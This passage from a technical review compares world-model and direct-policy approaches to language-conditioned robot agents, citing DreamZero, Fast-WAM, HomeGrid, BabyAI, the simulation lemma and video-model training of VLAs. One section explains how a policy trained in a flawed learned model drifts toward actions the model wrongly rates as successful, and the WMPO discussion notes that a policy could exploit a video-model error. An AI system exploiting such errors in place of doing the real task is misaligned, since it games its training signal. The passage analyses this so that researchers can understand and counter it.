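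Training usually relies on flow matching, the method that many VLAs use for actions alone. For example, if one number in a demonstrated action is 0.2 and its random noise is 1.0, an equal mix of the two is 0.6. The network should output the noise minus the clean value, which is 0.8. Subtracting half of that from 0.6 recovers the original 0.2. Training handles the video latents in the same way. The network receives the mixtures but not the clean values or the noise, so it has to estimate each difference from the camera image, the instruction and the other partly noisy numbers. It can therefore use a noisy frame of the arm moving left to help predict the motor command, and vice versa.

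In the notation used for VLAs, with z for the video latents, a for the actions, 0 for clean values and 1 for noise, the joint loss is

L = E [ w(t) ‖ u([z_t, a_t]; past, l, q, t) − ([z₁, a₁] − [z₀, a₀]) ‖² ]

Here u is the network's output, q contains the robot's joint positions, and w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. The squared distance is the sum of a video error and an action error, so both errors train the same network. To act, the robot starts with noise for both the video and the action, and the network refines them together.

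### DreamZero

This loss comes from DreamZero, which is described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Ye, Ge and colleagues built DreamZero at NVIDIA from Wan2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. They added only small components for joint positions and actions, combined the views from several cameras into one image, and kept the text encoder frozen.

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of remote-controlled activity for a two-armed mobile robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The 7,200 recordings average 4.4 minutes and about 42 subtasks each. They chose variety over repetition because they expected video prediction to help the model learn from varied data. They used the public DROID dataset to train a separate version for a single-armed robot.

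Leaving out the joint positions, their starting point is the equation

p(o′, a | h, l) = p(o′ | h, l) × p(a | h, o′)

where o′ is now a short stretch of future video. The instruction l appears only in the video factor. Once the frames are known, in other words, the text should add nothing about the actions. For a request such as untying a shoelace, most of the language understanding then consists of picturing the right future, which web video may already have taught. The robot data have to teach what the task looks like with this robot's arms and which commands produce the movement. DreamZero is a single network, so nothing forces it to divide the work this way.

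It also strengthens the influence of the words through guidance, a standard technique in video generation. At each refinement step, the network runs with and without the text, and the robot uses

(1 + ω) u(with text) − ω u(without text)

A larger ω exaggerates the difference that the text makes.

On the two-armed robot, DreamZero predicts video and actions in chunks of 1.6 seconds. In training, it learns to remove noise from each chunk, given clean versions of the earlier ones. In use, the robot carries out the predicted actions while its cameras record what happens. The real frames then replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, and the next prediction starts from them. If DreamZero wrongly predicts that the gripper will catch a cup, the real frames overwrite the mistake, so it doesn't affect later predictions.

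Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero did much better than VLAs on unfamiliar tasks. Most of its failures began when it predicted the wrong video, which the robot then carried out accurately. This fits the idea that language affects actions mainly through the predicted future, and it means a better video generator should give a better policy.

However, the predicted video does not need to be sharp. A final training stage called DreamZero-Flash teaches the network to produce clean actions while the video is still, on average, seven-eighths noise, and this barely reduced performance.

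### Fast-WAM and latent prediction

DreamZero and UniPi are explicit WAMs, which generate a future while they act. A latent WAM predicts the future only during training. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, argue for the latent design. They write the policy of an explicit WAM as

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

where v is the imagined future. After averaging over every v, the result depends only on the observation o and the instruction l, so a network could learn it directly. The imagined future also contains no new information about the scene, since the network produced it from o and l. Generating it might still help by giving the network more computation before it acts, much as written working can help with a sum. But prediction could also be valuable mainly because it teaches the network better features.

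Fast-WAM separates these two possible benefits. It combines a video Transformer of 5 billion parameters with an action network of 1 billion, and its loss is

L = L_action + λ L_video

where both parts use flow matching and λ sets the weight of the video. During training, the network processes the current frame, noisy future frames and noisy actions. The future frames and the actions can each draw on the current frame but not on each other. Yuan and colleagues can therefore delete the future frames when the robot acts, and the action network loses no input it ever had. The current frame passes through the video Transformer once, and the action network refines its actions from the resulting features.

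In matched comparisons, leaving out video training hurt performance far more than not generating imagined futures when acting. Yuan and colleagues conclude that prediction may be useful mainly as a training signal. If so, the best robot policy may be one that learns to predict the future during training but, like a VLA, chooses actions without predicting it first.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, present evidence that imagined futures also matter during action. They altered the generated futures that policies could draw on while choosing a robot's actions. Mixing in noise at a strength of up to 0.5 changed the actions by less than 1%. But swapping the future's two time slots cut success rates by 6 to 11 percentage points on familiar tasks, and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and layouts.

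These policies clearly relied on the order of predicted events and hardly at all on their details. However, a network that always has a future available in training will probably learn to use it, even if it could have managed without one. Policies trained separately without access to the future provide better evidence. They did worse on LIBERO-Plus but slightly better on familiar tasks.

An agent can also use a prediction without fully generating the video. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the video Transformer the current frame and future slots filled with noise, runs it once, and lets the action network read the internal features that form in those slots. Using these features raised the success rate of a retrained Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%. A second change, which trained part of the network to match a compact code for how the scene changes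 between a current and a future frame, gave 54.8% on its own and 76.7% when combined with the first. Access to predictions thus helped far more when training also directed the network towards changes that matter for control.

### Is a world action model model-based?

Du and colleagues describe UniPi as learning a world model and planning at the same time. But its generator learns only which futures tend to follow an instruction when a demonstrator is in control, so, as in the earlier Messenger example, it cannot show the result of a chosen action.

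The instruction can make this problem worse. Suppose every demonstration labelled "put the cup on the shelf" ends with the cup on the shelf. The network can reduce its video error by learning that these words predict that ending. If a user then asks what happens when the gripper closes beside the cup, the network may still show the cup arriving on the shelf, because no demonstration paired those words with a miss. The words are evidence about what the demonstrator will do, whereas the manual in EMMA-LWM is evidence about how the ferry will move regardless of what the player does.

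Whether a WAM can work as a forward model, predicting the result of a given action, depends on what its video predictor receives in training. Tang and colleagues' classification helps to sort WAMs.

| Design | Example | Can it predict the result of a chosen action? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates video, then finds actions | UniPi | No, the generator receives no actions |
| Refines video and actions together at the same noise level | DreamZero | Not reliably |
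| Trains on video and actions separately | Fast-WAM | No, the future frames cannot draw on the actions |
| Predicts video from actions | GigaWorld-Policy | Yes |
| Trains on several prediction tasks, including video from actions | Unified World Models, Motus, LDA-1B, OneWM | Yes |

DreamZero is the least clear case. A forward prediction starts with a clean action and a completely noisy future, but DreamZero's main training always adds equal noise to both. Fixing the actions and generating only the video would therefore give the network a combination of noise levels it was not trained on. DreamZero-Flash may do better, since its training sometimes combines nearly clean actions with very noisy video, but Ye and colleagues introduced it for speed. Dividing probabilities, as in the earlier junction example, is impractical here because flow matching makes it easy to generate samples but hard to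 compute their probabilities.

A "yes" in the table means that the model accepts a chosen action as input, but its prediction may still be wrong for actions that demonstrators rarely took. Web video may help a little because it shows many dropped cups, but it does not show which motor commands would make this robot drop one.

Learning to predict an action's result also seems to help training only a little. Tang and colleagues trained one network to imitate demonstrations, with and without added prediction tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, training on imitation alone gave a 78.0% success rate. Adding video generation without actions as an input raised this to 81.2%, while adding video prediction from actions helped only marginally. On familiar tasks with a humanoid robot, imitation alone worked best.

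Tang and colleagues suggest that predicting video without knowing the action teaches richer features because more futures are possible. Predicting video from actions and actions from video did help on LIBERO-Plus when these tasks were added to imitation and video generation for only the last fifth of training, bringing success to 83.2%. These results support learning from prediction, at least for unfamiliar conditions, but most of the benefit came from a task that does not produce a usable forward model. None of the policies compared possible actions before moving, and a forward model should help most with that comparison.

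## Instructions versus descriptions of how the world works

Supporters of all four positions accept that an agent can learn to follow instructions without a world model. They disagree about descriptions. Lin and colleagues expect an agent to learn descriptions poorly from reward, because a description is often only weakly related to the best action.

### Why reward may teach descriptions poorly

Their remark about the bowls shows the problem. Suppose a household agent cleans up half the time and serves dinner the other half, and it hears one of two remarks.

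| Remark | Best action when cleaning up | Best action when serving dinner | What the cabinet contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I put the bowls away" | Leave the bowls | Fetch the bowls | Bowls |
| "I left the bowls out" | Put the bowls away | Leave the bowls | No bowls |

Over both tasks together, the remark gives the agent one full bit of information about what is in the cabinet and none about whether to handle the bowls.

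A policy gradient runs into trouble here. When the agent cleans up after "I put the bowls away", reward makes leaving the bowls more likely after that remark. When it serves dinner, reward makes leaving them less likely by the same amount. The updates cancel until the network learns to combine the remark with the task. With m facts and n tasks, a direct policy may have to learn up to m × n combinations from reward. A world model can learn the m facts from what the agent sees, whatever its task, and the n tasks from rewards, and the policy can practise the combinations in imagination. (This is the worst case for the direct policy, since a network can carry over what it learns between similar tasks.)

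The argument depends on the agent having several tasks. In Messenger the task is always to deliver the message, so "the plane has the secret papers" always means the agent should visit the plane first. That may be why EMMA could learn such sentences from reward. Nguyen and Lee are more cautious than Lin and colleagues, writing only that learning to map descriptions to actions "might be challenging" for a direct policy.

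### HomeGrid

Lin and colleagues tested the argument in HomeGrid, where an agent moves around a three-room house and sees only the nine cells around it. It has to find, fetch or move objects, put them in bins, or open the bins. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each completed task and then gets a new task, until the episode ends after 100 steps.

The positions of objects and bins change between episodes, and so does the action that opens each bin (pedal, grasp or lift). The wrong action breaks the bin, either for five steps or permanently. Objects also occasionally move during an episode. The agent can discover all this itself, but hints can save it time.

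| Kind of language | Example | Number of possible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "get the bottle" | 38 |
| Future observations | "the plates are in the kitchen" | 45 |
| Dynamics | "pedal to open the compost bin" | 9 |
| Corrections | "no, turn around" | 1 |

A program generates the sentences from templates. The agent receives corrections only when it has moved away from its current goal. It receives the dynamics hints before it can move, and everything else while it acts.

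Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang and two direct policies, IMPALA and R2D2, on the task alone and on the task with each of three kinds of hint. They trained each agent for 50 million steps per condition, with two random seeds. Both direct policies feed images and words into a recurrent network and learn from reward.

IMPALA hardly learned the tasks. R2D2 learned to use the task instructions and the corrections, but its performance fell as the language became more diverse. On their project page, Lin and colleagues write more loosely that the direct policies "often do worse" with language beyond instructions. Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task alone. Each condition added only one kind of hint, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would perform with all three kinds at once.

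R2D2's success with corrections fits the argument, because "no, turn around" calls for much the same response in every task. A sentence about opening the compost bin matters directly in only 5 of the 38 tasks: opening that bin and putting each of the four kinds of object in it. Dynalang can compare the sentence with what happens whenever the agent tries to open the bin, even if the attempt earns no reward.

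The argument doesn't fully explain why hints made R2D2 worse, since an agent that ignored them should have done as well as it did without them. R2D2 may have done worse because it had to remember its task while processing many irrelevant words. If so, its decline was partly due to memory or distraction rather than poor grounding.

### Instructions without descriptions

Dynalang also beat both direct policies in HomeGrid when the only language the agents received was the task instruction, so some of its advantage does not come from descriptions. Hints moved the scores of Dynalang and R2D2 in opposite directions, which is better evidence for the argument.

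Lin and colleagues also tested instructions in photorealistic scans of real homes. Crowd workers had written 10,819 instructions for 61 scenes, for example to leave the bedroom, go down the hallway and stop in the bathroom doorway. The agent saw a colour image and a depth image, and could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees or stop. At every step it received a reward based on its progress towards the goal. It also received 1,000 for stopping in the right place and −10 for stopping anywhere else.

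Over 30 million steps, Dynalang learned to complete significantly more of the instructions than R2D2. Reward was frequent in this test, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Perhaps predicting images taught Dynalang to make sense of realistic scenes, while R2D2 had to learn this from reward. Dynalang still did worse than the best navigation systems of the time, many of which used expert demonstrations or architectures designed for navigation. The success rates come from the training instructions, so they don't measure how well either agent would follow new ones.

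### How strong is the HomeGrid evidence?

Part of the gap in HomeGrid could come from Dynalang's extra computation. Dynalang had 281 million parameters. Lin and colleagues describe both direct policies as having about 10 million, although their list of settings gives 27 million for R2D2 in HomeGrid. They found no improvement from larger versions of R2D2 (37 million) and IMPALA (34 million), but even these were less than a seventh of Dynalang's size. Dynalang also trained on each stored step more often, with a ratio of 32 compared with R2D2's 7, if the two settings measure the same thing.

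All three agents learned HomeGrid from scratch, which makes the comparison fairer but less relevant to robot policies that use pretrained language models. Lin and colleagues also gave the direct policies sentence representations from a pretrained model, but these didn't help consistently across their tests.

The templates also allow only 55 different hints, so the experiment tests different kinds of information but hardly any variation in wording. This limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't explain R2D2's failure, since fixed wording should have made the hints easier to learn. Two runs per condition are too few to show how much the scores vary by chance.

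### A direct policy that benefits from more language

A result in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. The paper's agent is a direct policy that learns from recorded games to predict the next action, given the task, its recent experience and comments on its play. The comments consist of hindsight feedback on the agent's last action and foresight advice about its next one, and a frozen pretrained model turns them into vectors. In HomeGrid the agent learned from only 100 recordings, and its average reward rose as the comments became more informative and more varied.

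| Comments in training and testing | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.235 |
| Hindsight, from templates | 0.260 |
| Foresight, from templates | 0.305 |
| Both, from templates | 0.325 |
| Both, reworded by GPT-4 | 0.472 |

More diverse language clearly doesn't always harm a direct policy, but this result is only weak evidence against the argument about descriptions. A program produced the comments by comparing the agent's actions with an expert's, so most of them are closely tied to the right action, like the corrections that R2D2 also learned to use. The agent also learned from near-expert play, which gave it a correct or nearly correct action to copy at most steps.

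Another experiment by Xi and colleagues supports that argument. They forced agents to make a mistake and measured how often the next action matched the expert's. Training with hindsight comments raised this rate from 37.6% to 46.2% after a wrong turn and from 37.4% to 41.8% after the agent wrongly picked up or dropped an object, but only from 23.5% to 24.8% after the wrong action on a bin. The direct policy gained least on bins, where the comment left more to infer. If picking up an object was wrong, dropping it is probably right, but if the pedal was wrong, the agent still has to choose between grasping and lifting.

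### Pretrained policies

A direct policy built on a pretrained vision-language model might do much better than R2D2. The pretrained model may already represent that bowls someone has put away are probably in a cabinet, so the policy would only have to learn to act on it. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that gives such a policy varied descriptions and measures whether they help. Liu and colleagues later used HomeGrid for their own world-model agent, starting from the condition without hints.

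*Hi Robot* (2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to turn open-ended requests and feedback into short commands, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out. A description can therefore become an instruction before it reaches the policy that moves the robot. In their slides, Lin and colleagues consider the same approach, in which a language model might turn the remark "We're out of milk" into an order to close the fridge. They object that such a model understands language but doesn't learn from experience. This objection has weakened since developers began to train VLAs with reward.

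Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a policy uses its instructions, let alone descriptions. In *LangForce* (2026), a vision-language-action model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in both VLAs and WAMs. The robots mostly reached for the object that the scene had been associated with, even when asked for a different visible object. Yet a simple classifier could accurately identify the requested object from the networks' internal features. The policies had represented the instruction but had not learned to use it to choose which object to pick up.

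### Representation and learning

A direct policy can in principle respond to a description in any way that a model-based agent can. Once trained, Dynalang acts without looking ahead, so a direct policy with the same networks and parameters would behave identically. An agent that searches before each action is harder to copy, since a single pass through a network may have to replace hundreds of simulations, but a large enough network could still approximate its choices. The approaches therefore differ in how easily training finds the right parameters.

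Training a model on predictions doesn't always make language easier to learn, because descriptions help only when they contain something the model can't already infer from its observations. If the scene already reveals which object the demonstrator will pick up, the instruction improves neither the predicted action nor the predicted video. This may be why the WAMs failed in the same way as the VLAs.

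### Must a capable agent learn a world model anyway?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain a model of its environment, however the agent was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the bin, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

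The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a pedal opens a bin with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to learn this number from the agent's behaviour alone. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then press the pedal ten times and have the bin open at most r times;
- turn right first, then press the pedal ten times and have it open more than r times.

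The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent turns right when r = 6, because the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, and left when r = 7, because the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The switch at seven out of ten suggests that the probability of an opening is about 0.7. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the experimenter can estimate the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

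If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.23 when n is 10, 0.07 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 1,000. The agent can still miss rare events, because for p = 0.01 and n = 100 the bound is 0.015, which is larger than p. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have learned any transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best.

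In practice, agents don't have to meet the assumptions exactly. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average.

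*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or don't see the full state, provided δ is below ½. But the goals must refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that where an agent is not competent, its policy fits more than one possible model.

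Further evidence comes from agents that learn values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes how to extract a world model from such an agent's value estimates. For a simulated arm trained to reach just four goals, a policy trained in the extracted model was close to optimal on three tasks. Agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate models.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, and that this removes a major reason for avoiding explicit world models. Supporters of direct policies can reply that an agent trained successfully on reward learns a model anyway, so no one has to train one separately. The theorem concerns what a successful agent has learned, so it doesn't settle which way of learning it is quickest. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

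The theorem also applies only indirectly to language. It covers new goals in one environment, while descriptions often concern changes to the environment, and Richens and colleagues note that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge. Applied separately to each manual, the theorem would imply that an agent that achieved many long goals under every manual must contain a language-conditioned world model. But Messenger has only one goal. HomeGrid's tasks mostly involve two or three subgoals, and for p = 0.5 the bound is then at least 0.5, which excludes no estimate. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that either Dynalang or R2D2 needed a world model to do well in HomeGrid.

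## How much experience each approach needs

The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently capable agent ends up with a model of its environment, however it learns. Developers still have to choose a way for it to learn, and that choice depends in large part on how much experience each approach needs.

Researchers count experience in different units. In games they usually count environment steps, one per action. In imitation learning they count demonstrations, and in robotics they count trajectories (complete attempts at a task) or hours of robot time. The units also differ in how hard they are to collect. A step in a simulator takes very little compute, a demonstration takes a person's time, and an attempt by a real robot needs supervision and someone to put the objects back, and carries some risk of damage. Steps that an agent takes inside its own world model don't count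 as experience, although they do use compute. Most studies also leave out the pretraining data, which can far exceed everything they count.

### BabyAI

The *BabyAI* platform has 19 levels of increasing difficulty. An agent in a small grid world sees only the cells near it and receives instructions in a synthetic subset of English. The tasks range from walking to a red ball to carrying out long combinations of instructions that involve several rooms, locked doors and objects to move. A hand-written program, the bot, supplies demonstrations in place of a human teacher. Researchers report each agent's success rate and the number of episodes or demonstrations it needed.

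The first agents were direct policies that learned from reward or by imitating the bot. *BabyAI* concluded from their results that deep learning was not yet efficient enough to learn a compositional language, one in which known words combine into new instructions. Two years later, *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three minor changes to the agent's network. These made reinforcement learning up to three times as efficient and raised the performance of imitation learning on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%. If small changes to a network can reduce the experience needed by up to two thirds, a difference of that size between two agents is weak evidence about whether a world model matters.

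In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained six kinds of agent on a smaller dataset, with 2,000 expert demonstrations for each of six levels. The table shows the results for plain imitation and for the best of the six, Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the recent history and a target total reward.

| Level | What the agent must do | Steps per demonstration | Imitation | Decision Transformer |
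|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball | 5 | 94% | 99% |
| GoToLocal | Go to a named object in the room | 5 | 74% | 80% |
| PutNextLocal | Put one named object next to another | 12 | 12% | 13% |
| UnlockLocalDist | Find the key and unlock a door | 16 | 54% | 85% |
| GoToSeq | Visit several objects in the right order | 74 | 52% | 70% |
| BossLevel | Any combination of the above | 82 | 31% | 45% |

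A demonstration of BossLevel contains about fifteen times as many steps as one of GoToRedBall, so the same number of demonstrations provides more experience on BossLevel. However, task length doesn't explain the results, since the agents almost always fail at PutNextLocal, which takes only 12 steps. They may fail because they have to work out which of two named objects to carry.

### One model for many tasks

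The main argument that world models save experience is the one that Zhang and colleagues make about the slippery floor: a model-free robot needs new data for each of its m policies, whereas a model-based robot needs new data only for its one model. If each policy needs n new attempts and the model needs k, the costs are

model-free: m × n

model-based: k

Suppose a household robot has a separate policy for each task, and needs 50 attempts to adapt one policy to a slippery floor and 400 to adapt its model. With four tasks, adapting the policies directly takes 200 attempts, half as many as adapting the model. The two approaches take the same number of attempts at eight tasks. With 40 tasks, adapting the policies takes 2,000 attempts, while adapting the model still takes 400.

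The experience the model needs stays at k only if the data cover what every task requires. Data on how a robot's wheels slip, for example, may not cover how a full bucket slides. The robot must also recognise success on each task without further data, which it can do if a developer supplies a reward function for each one.

A language-conditioned model can in principle reduce k to zero, because a sentence about the floor replaces the 400 attempts. The model still needs experience beforehand. EMMA-LWM, for example, needed 100,000 recorded games before it could use a new manual. Those games were easy to record, but 100,000 attempts on a real robot would be much harder to collect.

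This argument for using a model does not apply when there is only one task. A model can still reduce the experience needed, because the agent can practise thousands of times in a model learned from the same few recordings. How much this helps depends on which errors the model makes.

### How model errors grow

The standard result about model errors is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version for an environment and a model with the same states, actions, discount γ and rewards, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. They differ only in their transition functions, T for the environment and T̂ for the model. For any fixed policy,

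|V̂ − V| ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² × E[TV(T̂, T)]

V is the policy's expected discounted reward in the environment, and V̂ is its expected discounted reward in the model. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that T̂ and T assign to any one event. E averages this gap over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the model.

Suppose the model's next-step predictions are never off by more than one percentage point, so TV is at most 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the lemma limits the error to 1.8. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 but the limit is 198, which is larger than any possible error.

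The real error can be well below the limit and still be serious. Imagine a robot that earns 1 on every step while it stays upright and that in reality never falls. The model wrongly gives it a 1% chance of falling on each step, after which it can't get up. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but the model's estimate is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3

An error of one percentage point per step roughly halved the estimate. An error of two points would reduce it to 33.6, so doubling the error less than doubles the reduction. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound that also grows less than proportionally with the error and cannot be improved, even by a constant factor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their paper to argue that better results must come from changing what a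 simulator learns to get right, rather than from a tighter analysis of its errors.

According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the squared term in the lemma is why some methods keep imagined rollouts to fewer than ten steps.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the main problem is the error in each single step, not its accumulation. It points out that popular model-free methods often have guarantees that worsen with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the error of a model-based planner grows only in proportion to the horizon. This is compatible with the lemma above, because one of its two factors of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the size of the total reward and disappears if the total reward per episode is at most 1, as in most robot tasks. The lemma requires the single-step error to be small in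 total variation distance, which is hard to measure or minimise, so learning algorithms maximise the likelihood of the data instead.

This matters particularly for video models. A slightly blurred frame never exactly matches a real one, so the total variation distance can be 1, its maximum, even if the blur makes no difference to the robot. The lemma helps explain how errors spread in such models but gives no useful guarantee about them. Only experiments can show whether a policy can learn in an imperfect video model.

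### How a policy exploits a flawed model

The lemma applies to a fixed policy, whereas training moves the policy towards actions with high predicted success. Suppose a robot can push a part onto a peg either straight or tilted. Pushing it straight works 70% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. Tilting works 10% of the time, but the model predicts 90%. If the policy initially tilts the part in one attempt out of twenty, its real success rate is 67% and the predicted rate is 71%, so the model appears accurate.

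Practice in the model then rewards tilting, until the policy always tilts the part. By then the predicted success rate has climbed to 90%, while the real one has fallen to 10%. The policy now spends all its time where the model is wrong, even though the model is no worse than at the start. The 2022 survey describes another version of the lemma that accounts for this, with one term for the model's error on its training data and another for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data.

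Developers can keep imagined rollouts short, so the policy has less time to reach such places, or they can let the new policy make some real attempts and retrain the model on them. Real attempts are the most direct remedy, but they require some of the real experience that the model was supposed to save. QWM, the search method described earlier, does not train the policy on imagined experience.

### Training robots inside learned simulators

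Since late 2025, several groups have used video models to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), so we can now compare how much experience this saves with what it requires. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) started with a VLA trained to imitate 300 demonstrations per task in MimicGen, an ordinary robot simulator. The VLA then made 128 or 1,280 attempts, which were used to fine-tune a video model already trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. Most of those recordings show successes, so the video model needed the VLA's own failures to simulate failure reliably.

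The model receives four frames and eight actions, generates the next eight frames, and repeats this until the attempt ends. A separate classifier determines whether the generated video shows success. GRPO then trains the policy on groups of eight imagined attempts. Li and colleagues used the same method to train in ordinary simulators.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with two methods that had the same number of attempts but no world model. One was GRPO applied to the attempts themselves, and the other was DPO, which learns from pairs of recorded attempts, one successful and one failed. The table gives each method's average success rate on four tasks, where the original policy succeeded 33.6% of the time.

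| Attempts outside the learned model | GRPO | DPO | WMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| 1,280 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

WMPO did better with 128 attempts than either alternative did with 1,280. The comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage, because one update with the usual batch size takes at least 512 attempts, so 1,280 attempts allow at most two updates. Zhu and colleagues also tried a smaller batch and reported whichever result was better. Their experiment shows that GRPO is impractical with so few attempts, but not that it would do worse with plenty of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, where the robot could practise freely in a simulator, GRPO improved performance greatly.

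Zhu and colleagues also tested WMPO on a real robot that had to fit a square part onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. After 200 demonstrations and 128 further attempts, the original policy succeeded in 53% of trials, DPO in 60% and WMPO in 70%. Each was tested in 30 trials, so DPO and WMPO differ by three successes, which could easily be chance. In one example, the part got stuck in reality but not in the video model's prediction. A policy could learn to exploit an error like this, although they found such errors to be fairly rare.

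*AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in online experience on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of simulated household tasks. With a world model, its VLA reached about the same return as the paper's own model-free version in roughly 1/200 as many online steps. The world model's rollouts started from real frames and lasted only two steps, so errors had little time to build up, and the agent kept retraining the world model on new experience.

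The factor of 200 is hard to interpret. It excludes the recorded trajectories that the world model had already learned from (the paper gives their number as 1,000 in one place and 2,000 in another). Lu and colleagues consider this fair because such recordings are easier to collect than online experience. The imagined rollouts also rewarded the policy for every increase in the predicted chance of success, whereas rewards in LIBERO normally come only at the end. Part of the reduction in experience may therefore come from more frequent rewards rather than from the model's predictions of what happens next. Lu and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

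*World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a method that needs even less interaction. For each task, training starts from one camera image and an instruction. The policy acts for up to 40 steps inside WorldGym, a video model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, and GPT-4o judges from the generated video whether the policy has completed the task. The robot doesn't have to move during this stage, which takes one to two days on four GPUs. But the video model and GPT-4o can both make mistakes, and without new attempts by the robot, nothing corrects these mistakes as the policy changes.

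*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) deals with this problem by accepting some real interaction. Its video model predicts rewards as well as frames. After the policy practises in the model, it makes new attempts, the model learns from these, and the policy practises again. Two rounds improved success on a pair of real-robot tasks by 36.7% and 26.6%. These figures compare the robot with its own earlier performance, so they support correcting the model repeatedly but don't measure how much experience the method saves over a model-free one.

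The fairest comparison on real robots is in *Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which compares its agent with DSRL, a model-free method, after equal amounts of interaction. Both methods leave the VLA unchanged and train a small network to choose the noise from which the VLA generates its actions. Imagine-RL adds a world model that predicts the compressed images and the forces on the robot's joints that would follow each proposed action. The critic uses these predictions to estimate the action's value.

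Imagine-RL gives a prediction less weight if the model's recent predictions were poor. It multiplies the weight by e^(−ρ), where ρ is the size of the recent error relative to the data, down to a minimum of 0.05. A relative error of 1 reduces the weight to about 37% of its original value.

The four tasks included pushing in a USB plug and putting a peg in a hole. Each agent started with 50 attempts and made 50 more during training. Over 50 trials per task, Imagine-RL's average success rate was 23.6% higher than DSRL's in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 62%. The gain is far smaller than a factor of 200, but it was measured on physical robots, with the same number of attempts for each agent. Some of it may have come from the force readings and recent history that the new critic receives, rather than from the predictions.

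### Reading the environment's source code

All these robots had to learn their models from data. Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked how much experience an agent needs if it already has an accurate model that it can read. They gave the source code of simulated environments to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, and it wrote a program for choosing actions. In some environments Codex could test and revise the program, and in others it had only the source code and any recordings it was given. The finished program received the same observations as the learned policies and did not call the language model.

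On the six BabyAI levels, the coding agent's programs succeeded in 100% of episodes without demonstrations. Decision Transformer, the best learned agent, averaged 65% after 2,000 demonstrations per level. Demonstrations did not help the coding agent, which averaged 98.8% with 256 of them and 99.3% with the full dataset. In the main experiment, calls to the language model cost about $3 per level.

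BabyAI's code contains the grammar of its instructions and the names of its objects, so the coding agent could write the dictionary from words to objects directly, whereas the learned policies had to infer it from examples. The programs' 100% result on PutNextLocal, where the learned agents mostly failed, is therefore good evidence of the code's value but weak evidence about learning language.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also counted how many steps each method needed to reach 80% success in MiniGrid, a collection of similar grid-world tasks. They compared the coding agent with DQN, a model-free method that learns the value of each action, and with DreamerV3, the model-based algorithm on which Dynalang builds. They gave DQN and DreamerV3 up to 10 million steps and ran each of the three methods three times.

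| Task | DQN | DreamerV3 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key and unlock a door) | Not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
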